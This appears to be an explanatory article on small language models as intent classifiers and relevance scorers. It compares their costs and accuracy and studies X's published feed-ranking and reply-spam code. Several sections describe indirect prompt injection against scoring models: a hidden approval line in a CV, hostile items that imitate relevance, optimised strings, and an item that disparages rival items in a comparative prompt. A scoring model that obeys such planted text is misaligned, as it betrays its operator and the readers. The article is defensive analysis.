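# Small language models as intent classifiers and relevance scorers, and how hostile text biases them

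## What a scoring model does and who writes the text it reads

A scoring model is a machine-learning model that reads a piece of text and returns a label or a number, which ordinary software then acts on. Email spam filters are the most familiar example. Many products now use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for the same job. Its output may determine which posts a feed shows, which job applications a recruiter opens, or which of several AI models answers a customer's question. The text is usually written by a stranger, not by the operator (the company or person who runs the product), and the stranger may gain from a wrong label or score. This is called untrusted text.

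A classifier is a model that gives its input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". An intent classifier labels a request by what the person wants, such as a refund or technical help. It is one kind of router, a scoring model whose label determines which model, tool or handler deals with the request. A relevance score is a number that measures how well an item (a post, message, article, document or request) fits a query, a topic or a person's interests. Software can turn any score into a label by comparing it with a cut-off.

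Engineers build scoring models in two main ways. They can train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled, which then takes only the item as input. Or they can describe the task in words to a general language model. Software sends the model a text prompt, which for scoring normally contains the operator's instructions followed by the item. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is often one token and a rare word several.

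### One item's path through a daily digest

Suppose a service sends its reader a daily digest with room for 20 items. Every night, its software collects 2,000 items from forums, newsletters and news sites. Of these, 40 are relevant to the reader, 1,940 are honest but irrelevant, and 20 are hostile, meaning they are irrelevant but written to win a place anyway. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Even a perfect scoring model would have to leave out half of the relevant items.

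Suppose the reader follows news about heat pumps, and one item is a 300-word forum post in which a homeowner reports a winter's electricity bills after installing one. The software fetches the page, strips out the menus and formatting, and pastes the remaining text into a prompt. The instructions at the top of the prompt describe the reader's interests and ask for a number from 0 to 100. The model returns "82" as text, which the software has to convert to a number. The operator also needs a rule for replies that contain no number.

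The software then applies the cut-off. If the operator has set it at 70, the post passes, along with perhaps 54 others that night. The software sorts the 55 by score, and the homeowner's post ranks fourteenth and appears in the digest. An item that scored 71 and ranked fortieth is dropped because the digest has no room for it. The reader never sees the 1,980 items left out, so they can notice a bad item in the digest but not the good item it displaced.

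Some products lack some of these steps. A router, for example, has no ranking step because the label sends the request straight to a handler.

### Why the model is small

For this kind of work, a small model is one with up to roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or one from a provider's cheapest and fastest tier. Operators choose small models mainly because they cost less.

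Providers charge by the token, and OpenAI charges a higher rate for the tokens a model generates than for the tokens sent to it. One token is about three quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in Puter's developer tutorial *Claude API Pricing*, so the 300-word post is about 400 tokens. If the operator's instructions take another 600 tokens and the answer takes 10, each call uses about 1,000 input tokens and 10 output tokens. A night's 2,000 calls then use about 2 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

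OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) described it as a lower-tier model for common tasks, and that month it cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 and $40 in the company's November price list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's "hardest projects", and sorting forum posts is a simpler task.

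| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million input tokens | $0.20 | $16.00 |
| 20,000 output tokens | $0.01 | $0.80 |
| One digest, per day | $0.21 | $16.80 |
| One digest, per year | $77 | $6,132 |
| 10,000 different digests, per day | $2,100 | $168,000 |

The flagship costs 80 times as much. The ratio is the same for input and output, so longer items or answers would not change it, and neither do the discounts. OpenAI takes 40% off background requests that can wait up to eight hours, which suits a digest. That lowers the daily bills to about $0.13 for the small model and $10.08 for the flagship. If each model generated 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the undiscounted bills would rise to $0.71 and $56.80. A law firm might well pay $17 a day to keep one partner informed, but a free service could not pay that for each of its 10,000 readers.

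The gap depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same $8 and $40 for the company's top model, but Anthropic's cheapest model cost $1 and $5 when the programmer Simon Willison compared prices in July 2026, so the ratio was only eight. Prices also change quickly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, by 80% to $0.20 and $1.20, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. That implies a price of $1 and $6 before the cut. A night's scoring that cost $2.12 in mid-July cost $0.21 by late September.

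Speed also matters. The published measurements cover slightly older models and come from different sites, so the comparison is rough. The cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, took about one second to begin its reply at the fastest provider listed by OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The expensive one, GPT-6 Astra, took 3.3 seconds to begin its answer at its lowest effort setting and 267 seconds at its highest, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Once the reply has begun, Luna generates 127 tokens a second at that provider and Astra 39, according to the same sources, but this difference hardly matters for a ten-token answer.

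Making 2,000 calls one after another would take about 35 minutes with Luna, just under two hours with Astra at low effort, and six days with Astra at maximum effort. Running 50 calls in parallel would cut the six days to about three hours, so a nightly digest can use a slow model. A router needs a fast one because a person is waiting for the reply, and the routing delay is added to the time the chosen handler takes.

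### Why a model can take data for commands

The model receives the operator's instructions and the homeowner's post in one prompt, as a single sequence of tokens. It uses all the tokens so far to compute which token is likely to come next. The score "82" is a likely continuation of that sequence, and any token in the sequence can shift the calculation, whoever wrote it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter intends the whole CV as data to be judged, but the model may follow the hidden line because it is worded as an instruction and developers train these models to follow instructions.

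This is prompt injection, a term Willison proposed in September 2022 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Scoring systems mostly face indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly but writes text that it later collects.

Engineers have fixed this fault in other systems. In the older American telephone network, control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's values, so the database never runs a value as a command. David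 C argues that language models have no equivalent, because underneath they only predict the next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

Prompts for current chat models contain special markers around the operator's text, the user's text and the output of tools, so Rijo's further claim that nothing in the sequence marks one span as the developer's orders is too strong for these models. Developers also train them to rank the operator's instructions above the rest. But the markers are tokens too, and the models learn the ranking from examples, which doesn't guarantee that they will always follow it. The training makes an injected command less likely to work, but an operator has to measure by how much.

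*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), by Zverev and colleagues, formally defines instruction-data separation and gives a proxy that testers can estimate without seeing a model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and in an ordinary model a word gets the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in an item. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of the data, so a word's embedding differs between instructions and data from the first layer onward. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. An operator who rents a model from a provider cannot make this change.

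Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if an outsider can trick it into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. David C suggests thinking of language models as deputies that nobody can make immune to confusion. On this view, the damage depends on how much authority the model has. A model that only returns a number cannot send email or spend money, but its scores determine which items get places in the digest, and a place there may be all that the author of a hostile item wants.

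### What hostile text looks like, and what its authors can do

Hostile text comes in three kinds. Instruction injection is text inside an item that instructs the model to give a particular verdict, like the hidden line in the CV. Relevance imitation contains no instructions but copies features that the model scores as relevant, such as the topic's vocabulary. An optimised string is a sequence of words or tokens, found by an automated search, that changes the model's verdict and can look like nonsense to a person.

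Relevance imitation and optimised strings can work even on a model that perfectly separates data from commands, because the model must still judge each item by its words, and the attacker chooses those words. For example, an advertisement for a boiler maintenance plan can be rewritten as a homeowner's diary about heating, which contains no command for a safeguard to catch.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Some know only that a language model will probably read their text, so they write something that might work on any of them. A black-box attacker can submit text and observe the result. On a public feed, the attacker can post and check whether the post appears, but an outsider can't check a private digest without being able to subscribe to it. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals. This is realistic when the operator runs a small model that its developer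 has published, since anyone can download a copy and test attacks on it.

Limits on posts and new accounts slow down an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed attempts may show up in the operator's logs. An attacker who practises elsewhere leaves nothing in those logs and spends little. One call of the size priced above costs about a hundredth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, so an attacker who guesses which model the operator rents, and roughly reconstructs the instructions, can test 10,000 wordings for $1.05. The same test costs $84 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which would not deter a company with something to sell. The most dangerous attacker is an adaptive one, who knows the defence or learns it by trying, and changes the text accordingly.

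Getting one item into the digest wins a twentieth of what the reader sees that day, and if many subscribers share an interest, the same item can take someone else's place in all of their digests. Rijo describes the same effect in StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark of AI agents that shop on the web, where an agent could recommend an acceptable product while a competing seller lost out unnoticed. In one of its tests, changing only a product's image raised how often agents chose it from 10% to about 77%. Those agents were choosing among products and the attack was not text, so the figure is little guide to how often a digest would fail, but it does suggest why a seller would try such an attack.

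### Honest mistakes and caused ones

Scoring models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. A post about swimming-pool pumps may score 75 for a reader who wanted heat pumps because the words overlap. This is an honest mistake, meaning a wrong verdict on a text whose author wasn't trying to influence the verdict. A caused mistake is a wrong verdict that the author shaped the text to get. The verdict must be wrong by the reader's own standard, so a journalist who puts "heat pump" in the headline of an article about heat pumps doesn't cause a mistake. The journalist is also writing to be found, but the reader would agree with the score.

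An overall accuracy figure can hide how differently the two kinds of mistake affect the digest. Suppose the model misjudges one in a hundred of the 1,980 honest items and all 20 hostile ones. It is still right about 98% of the time, but if the hostile items also score higher than everything else, they fill all 20 places. Twenty mistakes on honest items would rarely do that, because some would be relevant items that scored too low, and many of the rest would be irrelevant items that scored just above the cut-off and ranked too low to be included.

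Honest mistakes are also easier to predict than errors caused by hostile text. An operator can check a few hundred of last month's items by hand, and if the stream of items stays similar, next month's error rate should be close to the one found. Hostile authors, however, reuse wording that works, copy it from each other, and look for new wording when it stops working. The 20 hostile items in the example are one night's count, and there would be more if places in the digest became more valuable or easier to win.

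## How X uses language models to score posts

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, runs a real system with many of the same steps as the imaginary nightly digest, and much of its code is public. Its For You feed, the app's opening screen, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation system.

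xAI, the company that makes the Grok language models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, released a first version in January 2026 and a larger one in May. An August release made the public code 10 to 15 times bigger, as TechCrunch reported in a story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has kept changing the code since then.

X uses two kinds of model, which people often confuse because both are linked to Grok. A ranker called Phoenix predicts what a user will do with a post, based on the user's past behaviour. A separate service called Grox runs classifiers on the post's content.

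### From millions of posts to one feed

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the README file that introduces the code, sets out the steps. When a user opens the feed, the software loads their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates: recent posts from those accounts, and posts by strangers that a similarity search picks out from the whole network. This cuts millions of posts to a few thousand at most. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords. The ranker scores what is left, the software sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones, and a final filter removes any that carry labels for spam, violence and the like.

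All this typically takes under 150 milliseconds, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026), a walkthrough of the May code. A cheap language model needs about a second just to begin its reply, so it could not read hundreds of posts during the request. Grox therefore reads posts as they arrive and saves its results to a data store, where the feed software looks them up when a request comes in.

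### The ranker does not read the post

Every user, post and author on X has an ID number. The software multiplies the ID by one constant, adds another, and uses remainders to get a row number in a large table of embeddings. The released model does this twice for each ID, with different constants, so two posts that share one row will rarely share both. The ranker uses the embeddings in those rows to represent the post.

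xAI's *Phoenix*, the documentation for the ranker, lists everything that goes in. There is the user, then a history of posts the user has seen, each with its author, the user's actions and the part of the app where they occurred. Last come the candidate posts with their authors. The network returns a probability for each possible action, such as a like, a reply, a click or a report. It scores each candidate without reference to the others.

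None of these inputs contains the words of a post. Bessi (2026) likewise concludes, from a close reading of the May code in *xAI*, that the ranker has no information about a post's subject. The ranker is "Grok-based" only in that xAI took its transformer design from the earlier Grok-1 language model; xAI feeds it IDs instead of text. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the score now depends on how likely "Grok thinks" a user is to like a post. This describes the prediction accurately but could mislead readers into thinking that the Grok language model makes it.

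The live ranker might still differ from the released one, which is a small version for demonstration. xAI describes the released version as representative of the internal model except for changes needed at scale. Grox also has a task that turns a post's content into an embedding, but the published ranker does not take that embedding as an input.

An author can therefore raise this score only by changing what people do, or seem to do, in response to a post. Stuffing the post with keywords or hiding a command in it doesn't raise the score. Fake accounts can supply likes, and a provocative question in the text can draw replies from real people who would rather not have seen the post.

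X's notifications use a similar idea. In the repository for its older recommendation code, X describes a model that predicts whether a user will open a notification and engage with it. An operator who ranks an inbox this way gets the same partial protection from hostile text, but needs a large record of past behaviour, which a new product doesn't have.

### How the predictions become one score

The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

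Final score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for muting, blocking and reporting. Bessi found 22 terms in the May code with weights that engineers set by hand, although xAI claims in its README that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. X withheld the weights in January, citing security, and published them in August.

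Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, lists the weights as of early December 2026 in a thread (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). They include 0.708 for a like, 0.274 for a click, 20 for a reply between two accounts that follow each other, and −55.72 for "not interested". Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so a user who taps "not interested" doesn't take 55.72 points off the post. Suppose the homeowner with the heat pump posts on X, and the ranker makes the following predictions for a user who follows the homeowner and is followed back. The probabilities are invented, and the other terms are left out.

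| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.708 | 0.071 |
| Reply | 1% | 20 | 0.200 |
| Click | 20% | 0.274 | 0.055 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −55.72 | −0.056 |
| **Total** | | | **0.270** |

The reply term supplies most of the score even though a reply is unlikely. A 0.1% chance of "not interested" cancels out an 8% chance of a like. If the chance of "not interested" rose to 0.5%, the score would fall to 0.047. The software uses scores only to compare posts, so a score means nothing by itself.

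Before sorting posts, the software lowers the score of each additional post by the same author to stop one person filling the feed. With the example settings that Bessi uses, a second post keeps 65% of its score and a third keeps 47.5%. The software applies a different factor to posts from strangers. Bessi also found an alternative scorer that replaces the fixed weights with a learned model, but judged it to be an experiment.

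X also adjusts the weights often. Mick recorded a weight of −43.2 for "not interested" in August, and the penalty has since grown by 29%. If someone copies X's weights into their own product, X may drop those values within weeks.

### The classifiers that do read the post

A Grox classifier works much like the scoring models described earlier. In the code that nisalrenuja reproduces, it builds a conversation from the post, sends it to a language model and parses the reply. Grox also processes images and transcribes the speech in videos, so its classifiers can judge a video by what people say in it.

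One of them is called the "banger initial screen", after the slang for a very good post. According to Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, its outputs in the May code include a quality score, a description, tags, topic categories, a score related to minors and a score for "slop", which is slang for low-effort material, usually AI-generated. X's exact definition of slop, if it has one, is probably in the prompt, which is not public.

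Grox affects the feed most clearly through safety labels. It classifies posts for spam and for breaches of X's terms of service, the labels are stored, and the final filter uses them to remove posts. The labels also affect advertising. In the May code, the software won't place an advert directly above or below a post rated medium risk. A post that quotes another one takes the worse of the two ratings, so an author can't make a toxic post look safe by quoting it with a harmless comment. If the software finds no rating for the quoted post, it treats that post as medium risk. Bessi notes that the software refreshes the labels of posts less than five minutes old every minute, but those of older posts only once an hour, presumably because new posts are still being classified. A hostile post may therefore circulate briefly before it is labelled.

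How topic categories affect the feed is less certain. Grok produces a list of current topics, which the classifier uses when it sorts posts. The feed also has a separate search for users who ask for a topic and for some new users with little history. That search probably uses the categories, but the write-ups of the code don't show this connection.

Aras traces the quality and slop scores to the step that writes them out, but finds that the public code doesn't show how the live system uses them. YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* reports that a quality score of 0.4 is the threshold for a post's reach. That figure comes from one person's test of the May code, which is too little evidence to rely on.

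### How X scores replies

X's use of language models is best documented for replies. Replies compete for positions under a popular post rather than in the feed, and a spammer can use those positions to reach someone else's audience. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax, goes through the August code for reply spam file by file.

Follower counts determine which check a reply gets. If the author of the original post or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers, the reply goes to a scorer that runs on Grok 4 mini, with Grok 4.1 Fast as a fallback. The model receives the surrounding conversation and returns a score from 0 to 3. If the score is 0, the software applies a label named RiskyHighVizReply, which can limit the reply's reach. The software also stores the score separately. Replies in threads between smaller accounts go to an ordinary spam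 classifier.

Another check looks for coordinated spam across several posts in a thread. Before using the model, the software skips the thread if the original author has fewer than 1,000 followers or if the reply is less than two levels deep. It also skips repliers who have a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and their officials. Otherwise it gives the model the thread as numbered posts and asks it to refer to suspects only by number and never to flag the original post.

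The model's answer then has to survive three rules written in ordinary code:

- The newest reply must be among the flagged posts.
- The original author must not already have replied to the newest reply's author in the thread.
- The model must have flagged at least two posts.

If the finding survives all three rules, every flagged post gets a score of zero and, in most cases, the label. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* praises this arrangement as "a language model proposing candidates and deterministic code deciding". It protects honest users well, because one strange answer from the model can't bury a lone reply. But the rules can only cancel a finding, so if a spammer words their replies so that the model doesn't flag them, no later step in this check will catch them. The prompt includes the text of the whole thread, and in a spam case strangers with something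 to gain have written much of it.

Because of the exemptions, if the model flags a post by a government account higher up the thread, the software skips the label but still writes the score of zero. The same can happen in the Grok 4 mini scorer, which has no exemption at the start. In August, X launched a page called Under the Hood that shows some users the labels on their posts, but judging by the code, the page has no label to show in these cases. Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that only X knows how often this happens.

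X has since loosened its rules. It also applies automatic 30-day labels for gibberish, AI-written slop and replies sent within seconds. According to Mick, since 24 November X has not applied these labels to a reply if the post it answers mentions the replier by name. In December X extended this exemption to people answering someone else's reply to them. The change should spare people having a real conversation, though in principle a spammer with two accounts could produce the same pattern by having them answer each other.

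### Labels for posts that fish for replies

A ranker that rewards predicted replies gives authors a reason to ask for them. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July 2026 X was using Grok to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement. Those accounts lost their share of the revenue, but their posts could still rank well.

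On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, with the feature switched off. Since a release in early December, the feed software has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. According to X's description of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The share and click labels work the same way, and a post with the reply label now gets the click label too. In the worked example, the homeowner's post would lose its reply and click terms, and its score would drop from 0.270 to 0.015.

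The public code shows that X has built this penalty and connected most of it, but not whether the penalty is in force. Mick found that the last switch, inside the ranking step itself, is not in the public code. Mick bets that it is on, since X would hardly look up 200 labels per feed and then ignore them. That is a reasonable guess, but companies often run a new rule silently to see what it would change before applying it.

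The ranker doesn't use the text of a post, so it can't distinguish replies that people wanted to write from replies the author fished for. The classifier does use the text, and when it flags a post, the system removes only the part of the score that fishing for replies inflates. A post flagged by mistake can therefore still rank on its likes. But because the penalty depends on the author's own text, an author who fishes for replies has a reason to look for wording that the classifier misses.

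### What X has not published

The main omission is the prompts. According to a comment in the August code, X left them out "to reduce gameability of the system". Some of the instructions are still public, in the code that numbers the posts in a thread. SpaceXAI does publish prompts for its Grok chat assistant, but users have less to gain from knowing those.

For the same reason, X also withheld systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to the anonymous guide *What's missing*, X also withheld some rule files and the ranker's live parameters, and replaced several severity cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99.

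It is unclear which model X uses as its coordinated-spam classifier. The code refers to Gemma, Google's family of openly published models, but one name in the code suggests the second generation and another the fourth. Gemma models come in several sizes, so we can't tell whether the classifier is small in the sense used here. If it is an unmodified public model, spammers can attack it as a white box. Grok 4 mini is from a cheaper tier, but its name doesn't indicate how many parameters it has.

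Researchers were unimpressed by the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" and told Engadget that nobody could use it for real auditing. Lazzaroni said the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a ranker trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the rest of the code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, found Grok's role in prioritising posts unclear.

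The August release included the weights, and X gave outside researchers early access, which they used to train and run the Phoenix scorer themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the published scorer works, but not that X's servers run the same code with the same settings. Onyx Digital Intelligence argues that nobody outside X can check this without the live model.

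The gaps matter less to a spammer, because a black-box attack doesn't require the prompt. The Under the Hood page could help spammers by telling them which labels their posts received. For now, X limits the pilot to randomly chosen accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. This excludes throwaway accounts, but spammers with older accounts could still be chosen.

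## Choosing the model and the form of its answer

X's published code contains several kinds of scoring model, from a network that receives only ID numbers to a small Grok model that returns a score from 0 to 3. Someone building the nightly digest also has to choose a kind of model, a way to get a number from it, and whether to give it one item at a time or several together. This last choice matters a great deal when some items are hostile.

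### Four kinds of model

The cheapest kind is an embedding with a linear classifier on top. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), which anyone can download, have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They take the list from the network's last layer, at a special token that marks the end of the text. The smallest model's list has 1,024 numbers. The linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

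Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The operator trains only the weights applied to an item's embedding, so a few hundred to a few thousand labelled items are often enough. Alternatively, the software can compare the item's embedding with the embedding of a description of the reader's interests, which needs no labelled data. It embeds each item once and reuses the result for every reader. Comparing 2,000 items with the interests of 10,000 readers then takes about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. A command inside an item counts only as more text, so attackers have to find words that move the embedding in the direction they want. They can compute the embedding of any draft because the embedding model is public, but the operator's weights stay private.

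An encoder is a network that reads a text and returns a representation of it instead of writing new text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate it. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's parameters, together with a linear layer on top, to fit the operator's labels. This takes more data. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 4,459 text messages, while Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, used between 25,000 and 560,000 examples per task. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, encoders running on two CPU cores typically took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a short text and 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for a film review.

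An attacker can exploit any word or spelling that the training data linked to a label. BERT and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest, so an attacker can also hide a sales pitch by placing it after that point. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, accepts about 8,000 tokens.

A cross-encoder reads the query and the item together, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. The Qwen3 rerankers, which come in the same three sizes, work this way. They are trained on pairs of queries and texts, so an operator can start without labelled data. But every pair needs its own pass through the network, and 10,000 readers with different interests would need 20 million passes for those 2,000 items. Search systems therefore use embeddings to find a few hundred candidates and a cross-encoder to rank them. An attacker who can guess the query can write an item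 to match it, and the query for a digest about heat pumps isn't hard to guess.

Small cross-encoders can fail on complicated queries. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) tested queries with up to ten conditions. On film queries with seven conditions, the initial search scored 0.769 on nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered and equals 1 for a perfect order. Reordering those results with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker lowered the score to 0.568, while the 8-billion version raised it to 0.829. Splitting each query into parts and adding up their scores brought the small model back to 0.766.

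The fourth kind is a small generative model with a prompt. It needs no training data, and the operator can change the task by editing a sentence. It is usually the slowest of the four per item. Because it is the only one that works mainly by following written instructions, an attacker can use commands as well as vocabulary against it.

### Reading a score from a generative model

Before a generative model produces a token, it assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. If the prompt asks whether an item is relevant, yes or no, the software can read the probabilities at the point where the answer would begin:

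Score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.18 for the homeowner's post, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775. *MIPR* (2026) shows that the score depends only on the difference between the two logits, which here is 1.24. Substituting 1.24 for z in the linear classifier's formula gives the same score.

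The vocabulary usually contains several spellings of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up their probabilities. If the 0.62 consisted of 0.45 for "Yes" and 0.17 for "yes", software that looked only for "Yes" would compute 0.714. Some commercial services hide token probabilities, and the one used in that paper returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so "no" could be missing from the list. In that case, *ReGround* (2026) uses the probability of the token that the model produced, and it repeats the call if the reply contains no valid label.

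A yes/no question suits partly relevant items badly. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, asked for a grade instead, for example from 0 to 4, and computed the expected grade:

Expected grade = sum of (grade × probability of that grade)

The software first rescales the probabilities of the five grades so that they add up to 1. Here are invented probabilities for the homeowner's post and for the post about swimming-pool pumps, which a heat-pump reader doesn't want:

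| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Likeliest grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump post | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.96 |
| Pool pump post | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.05 |

If the operator asks the model to write the number, it will most likely write "3" for both posts. That is 75 on a scale of 100, so both pass the cut-off of 70. The expected grades convert to 74 and 51, so only the heat pump post passes.

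Zhuang and colleagues measured the difference on eight search datasets with one of Google's PaLM 2 models. With the same 0-to-4 prompt, ranking by the written grade gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.4445 and ranking by the expected grade gave 0.5022, mainly because written grades produce ties. Ranking by the yes/no score gave 0.4770. Written grades also vary between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models rated the same responses ten times each, and about one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating for that response.

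Reranking with a small model can give worse results than the initial search. In the study of multi-condition queries, when Qwen3-0.6B wrote a relevance number from 0 to 10, nDCG@10 on the simplest book queries fell from 0.753 for the initial search to 0.696. Scoring with yes/no probabilities gave 0.852, but the researchers had also switched to the trained reranker, so the gain can't be attributed to the scoring formula alone.

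Zhuang and colleagues found that scales from 0–4 up to 0–8 gave similar results, and longer ones gave worse results. The digest's prompt asked for a score out of 100, which is also harder to process because many models split "82" into two tokens, so software can't read its probability in one step. An operator whose provider hides the probabilities can ask for a grade ten times and average the answers, which would raise the nightly bill with GPT-6 Luna from $0.21 to $2.10.

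Reading probabilities also prevents an attacker from breaking the software by making the model write something other than a number, but the attacker can still shift the probabilities.

### Letting the model reason first

Evidence on ranking suggests that models score worse when they reason before answering, contrary to what many operators would expect. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned either to answer true or false at once or to write out their reasoning first. On a standard web-search test, the 8-billion Qwen3 model scored 0.712 when it answered directly and 0.664 when it reasoned. The 0.6-billion model scored 0.714 without reasoning and 0.601 with it.

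To find out why reasoning models ranked items worse than models that answer directly, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give its label twice, before and after the reasoning. Ranking by the early label scored 0.727 and ranking by the late one scored 0.682, although the two labels used the same words. They suggest that the reasoning text preserves which side of the decision boundary an item falls on but loses the small differences between similar items. This fits another of their results, in which extra training made the reasoning models as accurate as the direct ones but their rankings were still worse.

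For a router, which needs only the right label, reasoning may therefore do less harm, though it makes the user wait longer. Small models without fine-tuning are another exception. The untuned 0.6-billion-parameter model couldn't follow the direct format at all, and the untuned 8-billion-parameter model did better with reasoning on two of the three tests, one of them by a negligible margin. An operator who rents a small model should test it with and without reasoning.

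### How many items the model sees at once

In pointwise scoring, the model receives one item per question. In pairwise scoring, it receives two items and picks the better one, and in setwise scoring it picks the best of a group. In listwise scoring, it receives a list and writes out the whole order. With comparisons, the model doesn't have to use an absolute scale consistently, but a sorting procedure has to combine many results into a ranking.

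Comparing every pair of 100 items takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls. Sorting methods such as heapsort avoid most of these when the operator needs only the top ten. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Perić and colleagues, 2025) gives the pairwise heapsort figure below, and *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the setwise counts. The token column uses the digest's figures of 600 tokens of instructions and 400 tokens per item.

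| Format | Calls for 100 items | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 4,950 | 6,930,000 |
| Pairwise heapsort, top ten only | about 231 | 323,000 |
| Setwise heapsort in threes, top ten only | about 123 | 221,000 |
| Setwise from all remaining items, top ten only | 10 | 388,000 |
| Listwise, whole list in one prompt | 1 | 40,600 |

Making fewer calls doesn't always cost less. Repeatedly choosing the best remaining item takes ten calls but uses nearly four times as many tokens as pointwise scoring, because the model rereads the pool each time. Li and colleagues get a complete ranking in 50 calls by having the model name both the best and the worst item in each call. Comparing every pair among the digest's 2,000 items would take almost two million calls and cost about $280 a night with GPT-6 Luna, so comparison makes sense only for a shortlist.

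Whether comparisons improve the ranking depends on the model. Podolak and colleagues tested several sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model. Setwise heapsort scored 0.669 against 0.654 for pointwise yes/no scoring with the smallest size, and 0.706 against 0.643 with the largest. Li and colleagues found that very small models handle long lists poorly. When the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters picked the best and worst of the whole pool, it scored 0.401, below the 0.493 of the keyword search that had supplied the items. The 9-billion version scored 0.692. Reversing the order of the items before each comparison lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.131.

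### Keeping items apart

In a comparative prompt, the model judges each item with the others in its context, so a hostile item can lower the rank of other items as well as raise its own. If it contains a line claiming that the other posts are adverts, the model may rank the homeowner's post lower, even though that post hasn't changed. With pointwise scoring, the hostile item can still score higher and take the homeowner's place in the digest, but it can't change the homeowner's score.

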